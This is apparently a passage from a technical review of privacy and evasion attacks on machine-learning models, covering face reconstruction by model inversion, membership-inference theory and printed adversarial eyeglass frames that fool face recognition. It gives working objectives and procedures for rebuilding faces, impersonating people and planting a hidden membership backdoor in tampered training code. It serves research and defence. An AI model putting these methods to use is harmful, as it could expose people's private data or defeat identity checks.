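The objection to the warfarin study, that the formula works equally well on strangers, is weaker here. A model trained without Ana's photographs has no output for her name, so nobody can use it to rebuild her face. The leak depends on her being in the training data, but hardly on any one of her seven photographs. Differential privacy, the usual remedy, is ordinarily applied to single training pictures. It then limits what one photograph can change, but Ana's features are spread over all seven. Many people's photographs can be found by searching their names online,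 and for them the attack adds little.

### Deep networks and borrowed faces

Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *The Secret Revealer*, tested the 2015 method on three deep face-recognition networks, one with 152 layers. The networks had learned to recognise 1,000 people from 30,000 celebrity photographs. The attacked networks gave every rebuilt face the right name, but a separate classifier, which the team used to check the results, named none of them correctly. The pictures were meaningless patterns, in effect adversarial examples. A deep network gives high scores to a huge number of pictures that look like nothing recognisable, and a search that starts from a blank picture ends at one of them.

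Zhang's team restricted the search to pictures that look like faces. They used a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks that learn by competing. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z into a picture, and the discriminator D learns to tell those pictures from real ones. Both learned from public photographs of people who were not in the private set. The attacker then searches over z, not over pixels, for the smallest value of

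−D(G(z)) − 100 × log f_Ana(G(z))

The first term penalises pictures that look unreal, and the second penalises pictures with a low score for Ana. The attack runs for 1,500 steps from each of five random starts and keeps the picture with the highest score for Ana.

This time the checking classifier correctly identified 28%, 44% and 46% of the rebuilt faces, depending on the network attacked. It identified none when the team made faces from the public photographs alone, without using the attacked network. So the generator supplied the general look of a face, and the resemblance to a particular person came from the attacked model. Accuracy reached about 80% when the attacker also had the target's photograph with the middle of the face blocked out. With a public collection in which more people wore sunglasses, accuracy fell by more than 20 points, but aligning and cropping the pictures recovered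 much of the loss.

The team had trouble training a useful face-recognition model with differential privacy, so they tested that defence on handwritten digits. The attack still beat the baseline at an epsilon of 0.1, and lowering epsilon from 1 to 0.1 sometimes made it more successful. They suggested that noise that hides individual pictures may push a model towards the general features of a class, which this attack needs.

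Other groups improved the method without changing its basic idea. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Variational Model Inversion Attacks*, searched for varied pictures of each class and also applied their attack to chest X-rays. Peng, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, studied why the generator helps so much. The gradient of a deep network points mostly towards changes that make no visual sense. Searching through a generator filters these out, because the generator can only move from one plausible face to another.

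None of this refutes the objection about averages, and researchers' definitions now largely allow for it. Peng and colleagues describe the goal as "class-representative samples". The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) defines the attacks as attempts to reconstruct training data or its representative features. *No Prior, No Leakage* (2025) examines attacks that reconstruct the training set directly from a network's parameters. It proves that without some prior knowledge of the data, infinitely many training sets fit the parameters, some of them arbitrarily far from the real one. In its experiments, exact copies turned up only by chance.

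Image generators, which learn to produce pictures instead of labelling them, can reproduce exact training pictures. According to *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models* (2025), earlier researchers had to generate 175 million pictures with a diffusion model, a common type of generator, to find 50 that it had memorised. The paper's own attack extracted up to 698 training pictures in 5,000 attempts from autoregressive models, which build a picture piece by piece. The attacker had to supply the first part of each picture, so he already had some of what he recovered.

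Stored templates are another weak point in some face recognition systems, one that the 2015 attack does not target. A template is a list of numbers computed from a person's photograph. *LBFTI* (2026) assumes that the attacker has stolen a template and can run the system on any faces he likes. He uses the resulting pairs of faces and templates to train a network that turns templates back into faces. The test of success is stricter than a line-up because the rebuilt face must be accepted by both that system and one the attacker never trained on, and must also look right to people.

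### Whether the success rates can be trusted

The 2015 team asked people whether they recognised the rebuilt faces. Zhang's team used a second classifier instead of human judges, trained on the same people as the network under attack, and nearly all later studies copied this measure. The second classifier had a different structure from the attacked network, because a rebuilt picture might contain patterns that work only on that network.

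That precaution often fails because adversarial examples made for one network tend to fool others, according to Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025) in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*. They gave a checking classifier rebuilt faces that did not show the right person, and it still returned the target's name for 89% of them. It did so for fewer than 1% of ordinary photographs of strangers.

The team then rescored 27 attack set-ups by asking Gemini 2.0, a Google model that accepts pictures and text, whether each rebuilt face showed the same person as four real photographs. One leading attack's success rate fell from 91% to 28%. Another attack, whose generator was trained on faces in works of art, fell from 73% to under 2%. No set-up reached 80%, although the rates originally reported for several were above 90%.

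Gemini also makes mistakes. Four people judged each of 300 rebuilt faces, and the team kept the 215 on which at least three agreed. Gemini accepted 95% of the faces that people had accepted, but also 23% of those they had rejected. In another comparison against human judgement, the checking classifier wrongly accepted 44% of faces and Gemini 15%. The classifier's 44% is high, but well below the 70% to 99% measured in most set-ups when Gemini is the judge. It seems well established that the classifier accepts too many faces, but how many is much less certain.

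Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, argue that the usual tests understate leakage. They changed the error that a standard attack minimises and made its steps ten times larger. The attack's measured success rate on FaceScrub, a collection of celebrity photographs, rose by factors of 1.16 to 6.59. The largest increase, from 10.5% to 69.2%, was for a model defended by negative label smoothing, which alters the training labels and weakens the gradients that attackers follow. The defence had mostly stopped one attack from working at its published settings. Fredrikson's team had warned in 2015 that the same could be true of rounding.

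The two findings are compatible. Ho and colleagues corrected the scoring of pictures that existing attacks had produced, and Smith and colleagues made the attacks stronger but still used classifiers to count successes. The two teams more or less agree on defences. The table shows Ho and colleagues' results for the same attack on four versions of a 101-layer network trained on FaceScrub.

| Defence | Success by checking classifier | Success by Gemini 2.0 |
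|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 28.7% |
| Only the later layers learn from the private faces | 34.2% | 25.1% |
| Some shortcuts between layers removed | 43.5% | 19.5% |
| Negative label smoothing | 16.6% | 10.5% |

The defence in the second row cuts the leak by more than half on the usual measure, but by almost nothing when Gemini is the judge. Most of the measured drop probably came from adversarial patterns carrying over less to the checking classifier.

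As of October 2026, there is no agreed way to judge whether a face has been rebuilt successfully. Smith's team scored the same pictures from one model with two classifiers, an ordinary one and one trained to resist adversarial examples, and got 43% and 90%. They treat neither score as the true one. Human judges remain the most convincing test, but the largest recent check against them covers a few hundred pictures. It seems well established that an attacker with white-box access and a generator trained on similar faces can recover a likeness of some people from an undefended deep network, which the 2015 method could not do.

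The newest results also connect Carnegie Mellon's work on model inversion with its work on eyeglass attacks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes the success of some defences to models that rely on patterns people cannot see, the same patterns that make a model easy to fool. Smith's team tested a rule of this kind that predicts leakage from a model's accuracy on ordinary and adversarial inputs. On defences and training methods outside the original study, the rule fitted badly at first, scoring 0.32 where 1 is a perfect fit, but the score rose to 0.74 once they used the stronger attacks and the second classifier. If this relationship holds up, making a face recognition system harder to fool with eyeglasses may also make the faces in its training data easier to rebuild. Smith and colleagues leave open whether any practical defence can avoid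 that trade-off.

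## What can be proved about leakage from a trained model

The dispute over whether the warfarin attack leaked 22 points or 3 was about what to measure, so more experiments could not have settled it. In 2016, Wu, Fredrikson and colleagues argued in *A Methodology for Formalizing Model-Inversion Attacks* that examples alone were not enough to build defences against such attacks, or even to explain the danger precisely. They borrowed a method from cryptography, which defines security through a game with fixed rules for what the attacker receives, what he must guess and how he is scored.

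### With the model and without it

Leakage can be defined by a game in which a record is drawn at random from the training data. One attacker receives some facts about the record, may query the model, and tries to guess a hidden fact. Another attacker tries to guess the same fact without the model. The first attacker's advantage is the difference between their chances of guessing right. Both may use unlimited computing power, so the definition doesn't depend on how good any particular attack program is.

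When the researchers formalized the warfarin attack this way, they gave both attackers the patient's background and the frequency of each trait, but gave the dose only to the attacker with the formula. That attacker's advantage therefore includes anything the dose would reveal to someone who knew a little medicine but had never seen the formula.

They solved the game exactly for a very simple kind of model, one that takes yes-or-no inputs and gives a yes-or-no answer. Every combination of inputs is equally likely, and the attacker knows the answer and every input except one. The result depends on the missing input's influence, which is the probability that flipping it changes the answer. If flipping it matters, the attacker runs the model both ways and sees which result fits. If not, he can only guess. His chance of success is

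1/2 + influence/2

If smoking status changes the model's answer for 30% of patients, the best possible attacker correctly identifies whether a patient smokes 65% of the time, regardless of how the engineers trained the model.

A little noise in what the attacker knows can make this attack much less accurate. Suppose a model takes 20 yes-or-no inputs and outputs whether the number of yeses is odd. Flipping any input changes the output, so an attacker who knows the output and 19 of the inputs can always infer the last one. If each of those 19 inputs independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, the same method succeeds only 57% of the time. Wu's team called this effect "invertibility interference".

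They also proved a more alarming result about white-box attackers, though it is much further from practice. For any function of the input, there is a model whose layers pass each other only one bit at a time but which still reveals the function's value to an attacker who sees a single message. With 20 unknown bits, their construction needs about two million layers.

Wu and colleagues listed several limits of their game. It does not cover the case where another organisation collects similar data, trains a similar model and infers the same facts about the same people. They also set no threshold above which an advantage becomes a breach, because they thought this depended on context. The objection to the warfarin study applies to this game too.

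### The membership game

Samuel Yeom, Fredrikson and Jha changed the comparison in a paper they first posted in September 2017. Irene Giacomelli joined them for the later version, Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*. They compared an attacker's success on people in the training data with his success on other people from the same population, so that anything true of everyone cancels out. Their main game concerns membership inference:

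1. Draw n records at random from a population and train a model on them.
2. Toss a fair coin.
3. On heads, pick a record from the training data. On tails, draw a fresh one from the population.
4. Show the attacker the record, the model, n and the population's statistics, and ask him which way the coin fell.

The attacker's advantage is the fraction of training records they correctly call members minus the fraction of non-members they wrongly call members. It equals twice their accuracy minus one, so random guessing scores 0 and always answering correctly scores 1. Without the model, the attacker can't score above 0, because any given record is equally likely to be drawn as a member or a non-member.

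A model overfits when it does better on its training data than on new data from the same source. Yeom and colleagues proved that overfitting always leaks membership, using an attacker who needs one query. The attacker calls a record a member of the training set if the model classifies it correctly and a non-member if it doesn't. If a model is right on 99% of its training records and 80% of new ones, the attacker labels 99% of members and 80% of non-members as members. The attacker's advantage is the difference, 0.99 − 0.80 = 0.19, which is the gap between training and test accuracy. More generally, for any measure of error between 0 and B, an attacker who answers "non-member" with probability error/B has an advantage equal to the average gap in error between training and new data, divided by B.

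This is a lower bound, since cleverer attackers may do better. Even so, the threat to any particular person is modest. With an advantage of 0.19, the attacker is right 59.5% of the time overall and 55% of the time when he says "member". These figures also depend on the fair coin, which makes half the candidates members. If only one candidate in a hundred were a member, about 1.2% of the people he flagged would actually be members.

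For models that predict a number, such as a dose, the attacker guesses that a record was in the training data if the prediction is close enough to the true value. Yeom's team calculated the attacker's advantage assuming that errors follow a bell curve. The advantage is zero if errors are typically the same size on new records as on training records, and about 0.32 if they are twice as large on new records.

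Differential privacy limits every attacker, however clever. Suppose Ana's record is in the training data and someone swaps it for another person's before training. By the definition of differential privacy, the swap can change the probability that the attacker calls Ana a member by a factor of at most e^ε. After the swap she is a stranger to the model, so the rate at which he flags members is at most e^ε times the rate at which he flags strangers. His advantage therefore cannot exceed

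e^ε − 1

At an epsilon of 0.1, the limit on the attacker's advantage is 0.105. Above an epsilon of about 0.69, the limit exceeds 1 and no longer restricts the attacker, partly because the bound is loose. An attacker can't flag more than 100% of members, so the same inequality also limits the advantage to 1 − e^(−ε), which is 0.63 at an epsilon of 1. At an epsilon of 5, even this tighter limit is above 0.99.

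### Testing the theorem

The team tested the theory on gene measurements from rat eyes, the warfarin records and film ratings from Netflix. They trained regression models and decision trees 100 times on different splits of the data. When the attacker knew the typical error on both training and new records, the measured advantage followed the predicted curve. An attacker who knew only the training error did better than predicted, because an overfitted model's errors on its training data cluster more tightly around zero than they would in a bell curve.

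The tests on image classifiers compared this attack with one that takes much more computation. In *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016), Reza Shokri and colleagues trained "shadow models", imitations of the target whose training data the attacker knows. They then trained another model to recognise how the imitations respond to their own training records. Yeom's attacker made one query and needed to know only the model's average training error, which developers often publish.

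Both attacks found more than 99% of members. They differed in precision, the share of flagged records that were members. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, precision was 0.505 for Yeom's attack and 0.517 for Shokri's shadow models, so neither revealed much about membership. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 0.694 and 0.72 to 0.74. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small pictures, they were 0.874 and above 0.99. Yeom and colleagues describe their precision as slightly lower, which is fair for the first two collections, but on CIFAR-100 more than 12% of the records their attack flagged were not members, compared with less than 1% for Shokri's.

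### Leaking without overfitting

Yeom's team showed that comparing training and test accuracy can fail completely as a check for leakage, because overfitting is not the only cause. They imagined a training program that someone has tampered with, perhaps in a software library or a cloud service. The program uses secret keys to scramble each training record into a nonsense input and choose a random-looking label for it. It adds these pairs to the training data and then trains as usual.

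Anyone with the keys can later test whether Ana's record was in the data by scrambling it in the same way, feeding the result to the model and checking for the expected labels. With ten classes and three keys, a record that was not in the data would pass by chance about once in a thousand tries. Ordinary test data contains no such scrambled inputs, so the model looks normal on it.

In the formal proof, the tampered program can return any function, including one with a hidden lookup table. In the experiments, Yeom and colleagues used tampered training on ordinary image networks and found that large enough ones could store the extra pairs. The attacker's advantage was at least 0.9 on all three image datasets. For MNIST, the gap between training and test accuracy was under 0.02, so the simple attacker's advantage would have been close to zero. The tampering lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 4.7 points,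 which a customer without a clean model for comparison would be unlikely to notice.

Overfitting is provably sufficient for leakage but not necessary. The example of leakage without overfitting depends on a corrupt supplier, so it remained open whether an honestly trained model with a small generalization gap would leak much.

### Guessing a missing fact

The team defined the advantage of an attribute inference attack as its success rate on people in the training data minus its success rate on people outside it. By this definition, the warfarin attack's advantage is 3 points. The first version of their paper still called attribute inference "model inversion."

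They acknowledged that, under their definition, an attacker can raise his score by deliberately answering badly when he thinks a record was not in the training data. They considered comparing the attacker instead with the best possible guesser who has no model, as Wu's team had done, but then any accurate model would appear to leak. They kept their own definition because, they argued, an attacker who can do this must be able to tell which records were in the training data, which is itself a leak.

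They then analysed the warfarin method for an attribute with two equally common values. Let τ be how far the attribute moves the model's prediction, and let σ_S and σ_D be the typical errors on training and new records. If Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, the advantage is

Φ(τ/2σ_S) − Φ(τ/2σ_D)

Suppose again that errors are twice as large on new records. The attacker's advantage is 5 points for an attribute that moves the prediction by half a typical training error, 16 points for one that moves it by three times that error, and less than 1 point for one that moves it by ten times that error. The attacker learns little about anybody from a weak effect, but a very strong effect lets the attacker guess nearly everyone's attribute correctly, whether or not they are in the training data, so belonging to the training data adds almost nothing to the risk.

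Anyone with an attribute attack can turn it into a membership attack with the same advantage by guessing the attribute and answering "member" if the guess is right. Ben might have tried the reverse with Ana's three possible genotypes, using a membership attack to infer an attribute. An attacker who picks one of m possible values at random and checks it this way keeps only 1/m of the advantage.

On the warfarin data, trying every value did better than that, and better than the 2014 method. The warfarin models at the top of Yeom's range were badly overfitted. They did several times worse on new patients than on the patients they were trained on, and a near copy should be easiest to tell apart from the original record in such models. This may explain why the result seems to conflict with the later finding that membership tests cannot separate a record from a near copy. On the Netflix data, no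 method could reliably infer whether someone had rated a given film.

### Reading memorisation inside the network

In *Stolen Memories* (2019), Klas Leino and Fredrikson, both at Carnegie Mellon, studied leakage from honestly trained models. They started from the idea that a model may memorise its training data without making more mistakes on new data. The evidence of memorisation would then be in how the model reaches its answers.

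One example is a network trained to recognise faces, whose training set included a photograph of Tony Blair against a bright pink background. The network relied on Blair's face in new photographs of him, but on the pink background in the training photograph. It identified him correctly in both cases, so an attacker who saw only its answers would miss the difference.

To look for such habits, the attacker needs white-box access and his own data from the same population, but none of the actual training records. The simplest version, for a linear model, works as follows. He trains a proxy model on his own data, using the same training method as the target's owner. He subtracts the proxy's weights from the target's, which leaves mostly the target's peculiarities. For a record x with label y, he then computes

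m(x) = S(w·x + b)

where w and b are the differences between the two models' weights and constants for that label, and S squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A high result means that the record matches what is peculiar to the target. The researchers proved that the ideal form of this attack, in which the attacker knows the exact statistics of the training data and the population, is the best possible if each feature follows a bell curve and the features are independent within each class. The proxy approximates those statistics. On artificial data built to fit the assumptions, it kept 84% of the ideal attacker's advantage.

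Deep networks are harder because their internal features don't correspond from one network to another. Unit 12 of one network may respond to sunglasses and unit 12 of another to hair, even if both were trained on the same pictures. Leino and Fredrikson therefore kept the target's lower layers and retrained only the layers above them on the attacker's data. They approximated those upper layers as a linear model around each record, repeated the comparison at every layer and trained a small network to combine the results. An earlier white-box attack had avoided the problem by assuming that the attacker held up to half of the training data.

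The table gives results for five of their datasets. The simple attack is the one from the membership theorem, and the last column shows the better of two versions of the white-box attack. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Data | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Simple attack | Shadow models | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census incomes (Adult) | 86.1% | 84.9% | 50.6% | 52.4% | 51.6% |
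| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99.8% | 98.7% | 50.6% | 50.6% | 57.5% |
| Faces (Labeled Faces in the Wild) | 99.3% | 82.9% | 58.2% | 59.7% | 61.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.6% | 66.4% | 66.6% | 68.4% | 70.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 97.7% | 31.2% | 83.1% | 84.7% | 87.2% |

The simple attack's accuracy matches the theorem in every row. On CIFAR-100 the gap is 66.5 points, for which the theorem predicts an accuracy of 83.25%. The white-box attack adds only a few points where the gap is large. On the digits, where the gap is 1.1 points, the white-box attack's advantage is 12.5 times that of the simple attack. On the artificial data, where the model made no mistakes on training or new records, the white-box attack was still right about 60% of the time. So a small gap does not make an honestly trained model safe, although the extra leakage here was modest and shrank as training sets grew. With all 48,841 census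 records, the attacker's advantage was under 4%.

Leino and Fredrikson also thought that advantage was the wrong thing to emphasise. They considered it a worse privacy violation to identify even one member confidently than to identify everyone with slight confidence. They therefore raised the score a record needed before the attacker flagged it, and precision rose above 75% on every image network, including the one for digits. Raising the threshold on the shadow-model attack sometimes lowered its precision. Still, a precision of 75% does not give the attacker much confidence, and the figure again assumes that half of the candidates are members. If only one in a hundred were, it would fall to about 3%.

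Their tests of differential privacy are harder to interpret. At an epsilon of 16, a value that Apple had used in some of its software, the private models of the tumour, diabetes and face data gave less protection than dropout, a common technique that reduces overfitting by switching off random units during training. But private training had badly damaged many of the models. At that epsilon, accuracy on MNIST fell to 33%, and the CIFAR-10 model was no better than picking one of ten classes at random. The researchers had varied only the amount of noise and set everything else by rule of thumb. Because a useless model has little to leak, the results for those datasets are very weak evidence of how a well-tuned private model would do.

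### From average advantage to confident identification

The two games became a common starting point. In 2022, researchers collecting formal definitions of privacy attacks began with the papers by Wu's and Yeom's teams, then searched the publications that cite them. But the way the games are scored has changed in the direction Leino and Fredrikson argued for.

Advantage is an average, so very different attacks can have the same advantage. An attacker who flags 99% of members and 80% of non-members has an advantage of 0.19, as does one who flags 19% of members and no non-members. The second attacker can be certain that everyone flagged was in the training data, while the first cannot be certain that anyone was.

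In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2022), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues proposed judging an attack by how many training records it identifies while wrongly flagging fewer than about one in a thousand records that were not used in training. Most earlier attacks did poorly on that measure. Their own attack trains many models, some with a given record and some without, and checks which group the target model's confidence on that record resembles. At low false-positive rates, it found about ten times as many training records as earlier attacks.

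Language models are difficult for all these methods. They train on enormous collections of text and see much of it only once or a few times, so the gap that the 2017 theorem depends on is small. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Michael Duan and colleagues found that existing attacks barely beat guessing in most settings. Jamie Hayes and colleagues then tried Carlini's stronger attack on language models with up to a billion parameters, in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025). The attack worked, but in practical settings its AUCROC stayed below 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing. Commercial models are far larger, and few people outside the companies that build them could afford to train the comparison models that the attack needs, so a weak result against a commercial model may only mean that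 the attack was weak.

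## Trials with printed eyeglass frames worn by real people

In 2016, Sharif and colleagues tested their eyeglass attack by printing the frames and photographing themselves wearing them. No theorem could show that the glasses would fool a face recognition system, because the result depends on the ink, the lighting and the tilt of the wearer's head.

### What the attacker controls

The attacker in the 2016 study can change her appearance but cannot edit the camera's image. Sharif's team assumed she knew everything about the network but required that nobody who saw her would notice the attack.

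Earlier methods failed on that last condition. Masks made on a 3D printer could fool face recognition, and makeup and hairstyles could hide a face from it, but they attract attention. Liveness checks can also detect masks. Glasses are ordinary, so they arouse less suspicion and leave the wearer an excuse. The researchers give the example of a person who dislikes face recognition in shops and could plausibly blame any failure to recognise her on chance.

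Impersonation should be harder than dodging, because the system has to return one particular person's name rather than any wrong name. An impersonator might want to unlock someone else's phone, or to confuse the police by making cameras in distant cities identify her at the same time.

### Making a pattern that survives printing

The researchers first simulated an attacker who could change any pixel of her face. The attack always succeeded, and the average change was 1.7 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, too small for a person to see. It was also too small to print accurately. When the researchers printed and scanned such a pattern, the average error was 22.9, about 13 times the size of the change. Even if the attacker could paint the pattern exactly onto her skin, a camera would not capture it.

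People accept glasses of almost any colour, so the attacker can change the colour of a frame completely, and a change that large is still visible after printing. However, she can alter only about 6% of the image.

To find the colours, the team used gradient descent on an error that measures how far the network is from the answer the attacker wants. For a photograph x, a pattern r on the frames and a target t, the error is

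L(x + r, t) = −log( e^(f_t) / Σ e^(f_c) )

where f_c is the network's score for person c and the sum runs over everyone the network knows. On a ten-person network the error is 2.46 if the network is certain of somebody else, and 1.46 if it is certain of the target. A dodger puts her own name in place of t and makes the error as large as she can.

A pattern that minimises this error for one photograph may fail on the next. For the worn frames the team therefore minimised

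Σ L(x + r, t) + 0.15 × TV(r) + 0.25 × NPS(r)

where the sum runs over a set of photographs of the wearer. They had too little computing time to try many weights, and found that 0.15 and 0.25 worked.

Because nobody holds exactly the same pose and expression twice, the program optimized the pattern to work on 30 to 50 photographs at once. Glasses also slip, so the program moved the frames by up to three pixels and turned them by up to four degrees at every step of the gradient descent to keep the final pattern from depending on a perfect fit.

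TV, or total variation, deals with the camera, which cannot reliably record sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. It adds up the differences between each pixel and the ones next to it:

TV(r) = Σ √( (r_{i,j} − r_{i+1,j})² + (r_{i,j} − r_{i,j+1})² )

A patch of plain colour has a total variation of 0. In a fine checkerboard of 0s and 1s, every pixel adds √2, or about 1.41. Keeping total variation low produces smooth areas of colour, which also look more like ordinary eyeglass frames.

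NPS, the non-printability score, deals with the printer, which can reproduce only some colours. For one pixel of colour q, the score is the product of its distances from every colour p in a list of printable ones:

NPS(q) = Π |q − p|

The team multiplied the distances between a colour q and each printable colour on their list because the product is zero if q matches any of them. A sum would penalise a printable red for being far from a printable blue. To make the list, they printed a palette covering a fifth of all possible colours, photographed it and picked 30 colours to represent the more than 10,000 that came out. Printers also get colours wrong, for example by printing a different red from the one requested. The team recorded these errors and sent the printer whichever colour would come out closest to the one they wanted.

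Each step of computing the frame pattern took about 53 seconds on a laptop, so a full run of 300 steps took up to 4.4 hours. Printing the frames on glossy photo paper with an ordinary inkjet printer cost about 22 cents. The wearer then cut them out and stuck them to a real pair of glasses.

### The results on screen

The researchers attacked three networks. One was an existing network that recognises 2,622 celebrities, and the other two, which recognise 10 and 143 people, reused its first 37 layers. Each simulated attacker had three photographs, and the program edited only the pixels of the frames.

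Dodging worked every time on all three networks. Impersonation worked every time on the two smaller ones and in 91.67% of attempts (55 of 60) on the largest. The researchers suspect that, among 2,622 faces, other people's faces lie between those of some attackers and their targets, so an image altered to resemble the target is identified as someone else first.

### The results on faces

Sharif, Bhagavatula and Bauer, three of the four researchers, wore the frames. Reiter worked too far away to take part. The wearers stood at a fixed distance from the camera in a room without outside windows, kept a neutral expression and moved their heads slightly. Each had five sessions of 30 to 50 photographs. They wore no frames in the first session, and the team used those photographs to design the patterns. The other four sessions tested one pair of frames for dodging and one for impersonation against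 each of the two smaller networks. A random draw decided whom each wearer had to impersonate.

Without the frames, both networks identified all three people correctly every time. The table shows the results with the frames. Its last column counts an impersonation only if the target's score also passed the acceptance threshold, which was 0.85 for the ten-person network and 0.90 for the larger one.

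| People the network knows | Wearer | Dodging | Target | Impersonation | Impersonation above threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Bauer | 100% | Milla Jovovich | 87.87% | 48.48% |
| 10 | Bhagavatula | 97.22% | Sharif | 88.00% | 75.00% |
| 10 | Sharif, larger frames | 80.00% | Clive Owen | 16.13% | 0% |
| 143 | Bauer | 100% | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| 143 | Bhagavatula | 100% | Colin Powell | 16.22% | 0% |
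| 143 | Sharif | 100% | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

The paper's introduction accurately reports that all three wearers dodged recognition at least 80% of the time, but Sharif reached 80% only with frames that covered 10% of the image. With normal-size frames, none of his photographs fooled the ten-person network. The researchers guess that he was the only person in its training photographs who wore glasses, so the network had learned to associate glasses with him. If so, the same association probably helped Bhagavatula, whose randomly chosen target on that network was Sharif.

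With the threshold, the average success rate of impersonation over the six pairs of wearer and target fell from 68% to 54%. Two impersonations still worked every time, and two stopped working altogether. Suppose Ben had frames that made the laboratory's lock identify him as Ana in 16% of photographs. If the lock accepted whichever identity scored highest, and the photographs were independent, he would have about a 41% chance of getting in within three attempts. With a threshold like the one in the study, he would probably fail to get in. Sharif's team made a similar point about systems that limit the number of attempts, though they also thought that better patterns would improve the weak results.

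The paper reports no trial with wearers in harmless patterned frames, which would have shown how much of the dodging came from the pattern and how much from covering part of the face. The team's later work gives a rough idea. When they added harmless frames to test images, a similar ten-person network got 8% of the names wrong and a 143-person network got 27% wrong. Harmless frames produced a chosen target's name less than 1% of the time. So the 2016 patterns caused most of the errors, especially in impersonation, but dodging the larger network was easier than the 100% success rate suggests.

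The researchers also tried to hide faces from the Viola-Jones detector, then the most popular program for finding faces before another program identifies them. It runs a series of simple tests and rejects an area of the picture as soon as that area fails one, so an attacker only has to make a face fail one test. By editing pixels, the team hid 19 of 20 faces, but some of the changes were easy to see. After they digitally added glasses, a blond wig, bright contact lenses, dark paint under the eyes and a winter hat, they hid all 20 with much smaller changes.

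It is hard to generalise from the worn trials. The 30 to 50 photographs in a session all show one person in one pair of frames, so the study has only six impersonation cases, four successes and two near-failures. The wearers had designed the attack themselves, both networks were derived from the same parent network, and nobody tested daylight, distance or a moving subject. The researchers acknowledged that an outdoor camera would be harder to fool than an indoor one. The trials do show that the attack can work through a real camera when the frames are printed and worn, which the digital results could not establish.

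### A network that designs the frames

The smoothness and printability terms account for the limits of cameras and printers, but the team had no formula for what glasses look like. They had tried symmetrical and repeating patterns without much success. In *Adversarial Generative Nets*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2018) instead trained a network to design frames by showing it real ones. The same four researchers published the full study as *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2019).

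The researchers collected 26,520 pictures from image searches for glasses. A classifier removed pictures of cups, vases, brand logos and glasses that somebody was wearing, which left 8,340. A program then copied the colours and textures of each pair onto one standard frame shape twice, making 16,680 designs, and replaced any colour the printer couldn't produce.

The method extends the generative adversarial network, a pair of competing networks that later researchers used to rebuild faces. A generator turns 25 random numbers into a frame design, and a discriminator learns to tell those designs from real ones. The face-recognition network is added as a third network and stays fixed. Each update changes the generator partly to make its designs look more real (a quarter of the weight) and partly to fool the face-recognition network (three quarters).

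For dodging, the measure of success is the sum of the network's scores for everyone else minus its score for the wearer. The scores add up to 1, so this equals 1 − 2f, where f is the wearer's score. For impersonation, the measure is 2f − 1, where f is the target's score. Training stops as soon as the network is fooled, because training for too long made the designs conspicuous. One trained generator can produce many different designs, and the team printed the best of 48.

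The researchers also accounted for head movement and lighting, which the 2016 study had left out. They printed plastic frames with green dots and used the dots to fit each design to the wearer's pose as the head turned. They measured how printed colours change between dim and bright rooms and applied the same changes during training.

The same three people tested the new frames against four networks, two from the 2016 family and two from OpenFace, a much smaller design intended for phones. The team had trained all four on extra pictures with harmless glasses added, to make them harder to fool by accident. The wearers moved their heads up and down, left and right and in a circle, and the team checked about 75 video frames per attack.

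Dodging succeeded in 97% of video frames on average, compared with 67% for the 2016 method in the same setting. Impersonation succeeded in 68% (the paper rounds this to 70% elsewhere), compared with 31%. Success rates varied widely between wearers. The table gives each person's mean over the four networks, calculated from the paper's detailed results.

| Wearer | Dodging, 2016 method | Dodging, generator | Impersonation, 2016 method | Impersonation, generator |
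|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharif | 9% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Bauer | 96% | 99% | 50% | 70% |
| Bhagavatula | 95% | 99% | 43% | 64% |

Nearly all of the improvement in dodging comes from Sharif, the one person for whom the normal frames had failed in 2016. The old method already worked for the other two. Three wearers are too few to show whether he is a rare exception or whether one person in three would have the same trouble. If the old method fails for many people, the generator is a large advance.

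The 68% average success rate for impersonation leaves out abandoned targets. When an impersonation failed, usually because the design contained colours too extreme to print, the team drew another target at random and tried again. They went through 22 targets to get 12 results, one of which worked in only 3% of video frames. If the ten abandoned targets counted as zero, the average would fall to about 37%. An attacker who wants to impersonate a specific person cannot switch targets. In eight of the 12 cases, more than 20% of video frames passed the network's threshold, and in the other four none did.

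To test the effect of lighting, the team put a lamp to one side of the wearer and varied its brightness from that of a dim corridor to that of a well-lit shop. Dodging still worked in 96% of images and impersonation in 61%. For Sharif, dodging fell from 88% to 40% when the team left the light model out of the training, although with so few trials the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.06). The wearers held their heads still, so the team did not test changes in light and pose together.

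Pose mattered more. Against the networks from the 2016 family, each degree the wearer looked up, down or sideways multiplied the odds of success by 0.94, so ten degrees cut the odds roughly in half. But against OpenFace, tilting the head up or down made the attack more likely to succeed.

### Frames for anyone, and for other networks

In 2016, every attacker needed a pattern computed for their own face. The generator could design a few pairs of glasses that work for many people. The team trained generators on up to 100 of the 143 people that each network was trained to recognize, then tested the resulting frames on the rest. With ten pairs to choose from, 92% of the remaining people could evade one network and 94% the other. The 2018 version of the paper claims that about five pairs would let some 90% of the general population evade recognition.

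That claim goes further than the experiment, because the team added the frames to photographs on screen and nobody wore them. Only about 43 people were left over for testing, with one photograph each. The researchers also generated 100 pairs and picked the few that fooled the network most often on those test photographs, which inflates the result somewhat. A person counts as dodging if any one of the pairs works for her, but she would still have to find out which one.

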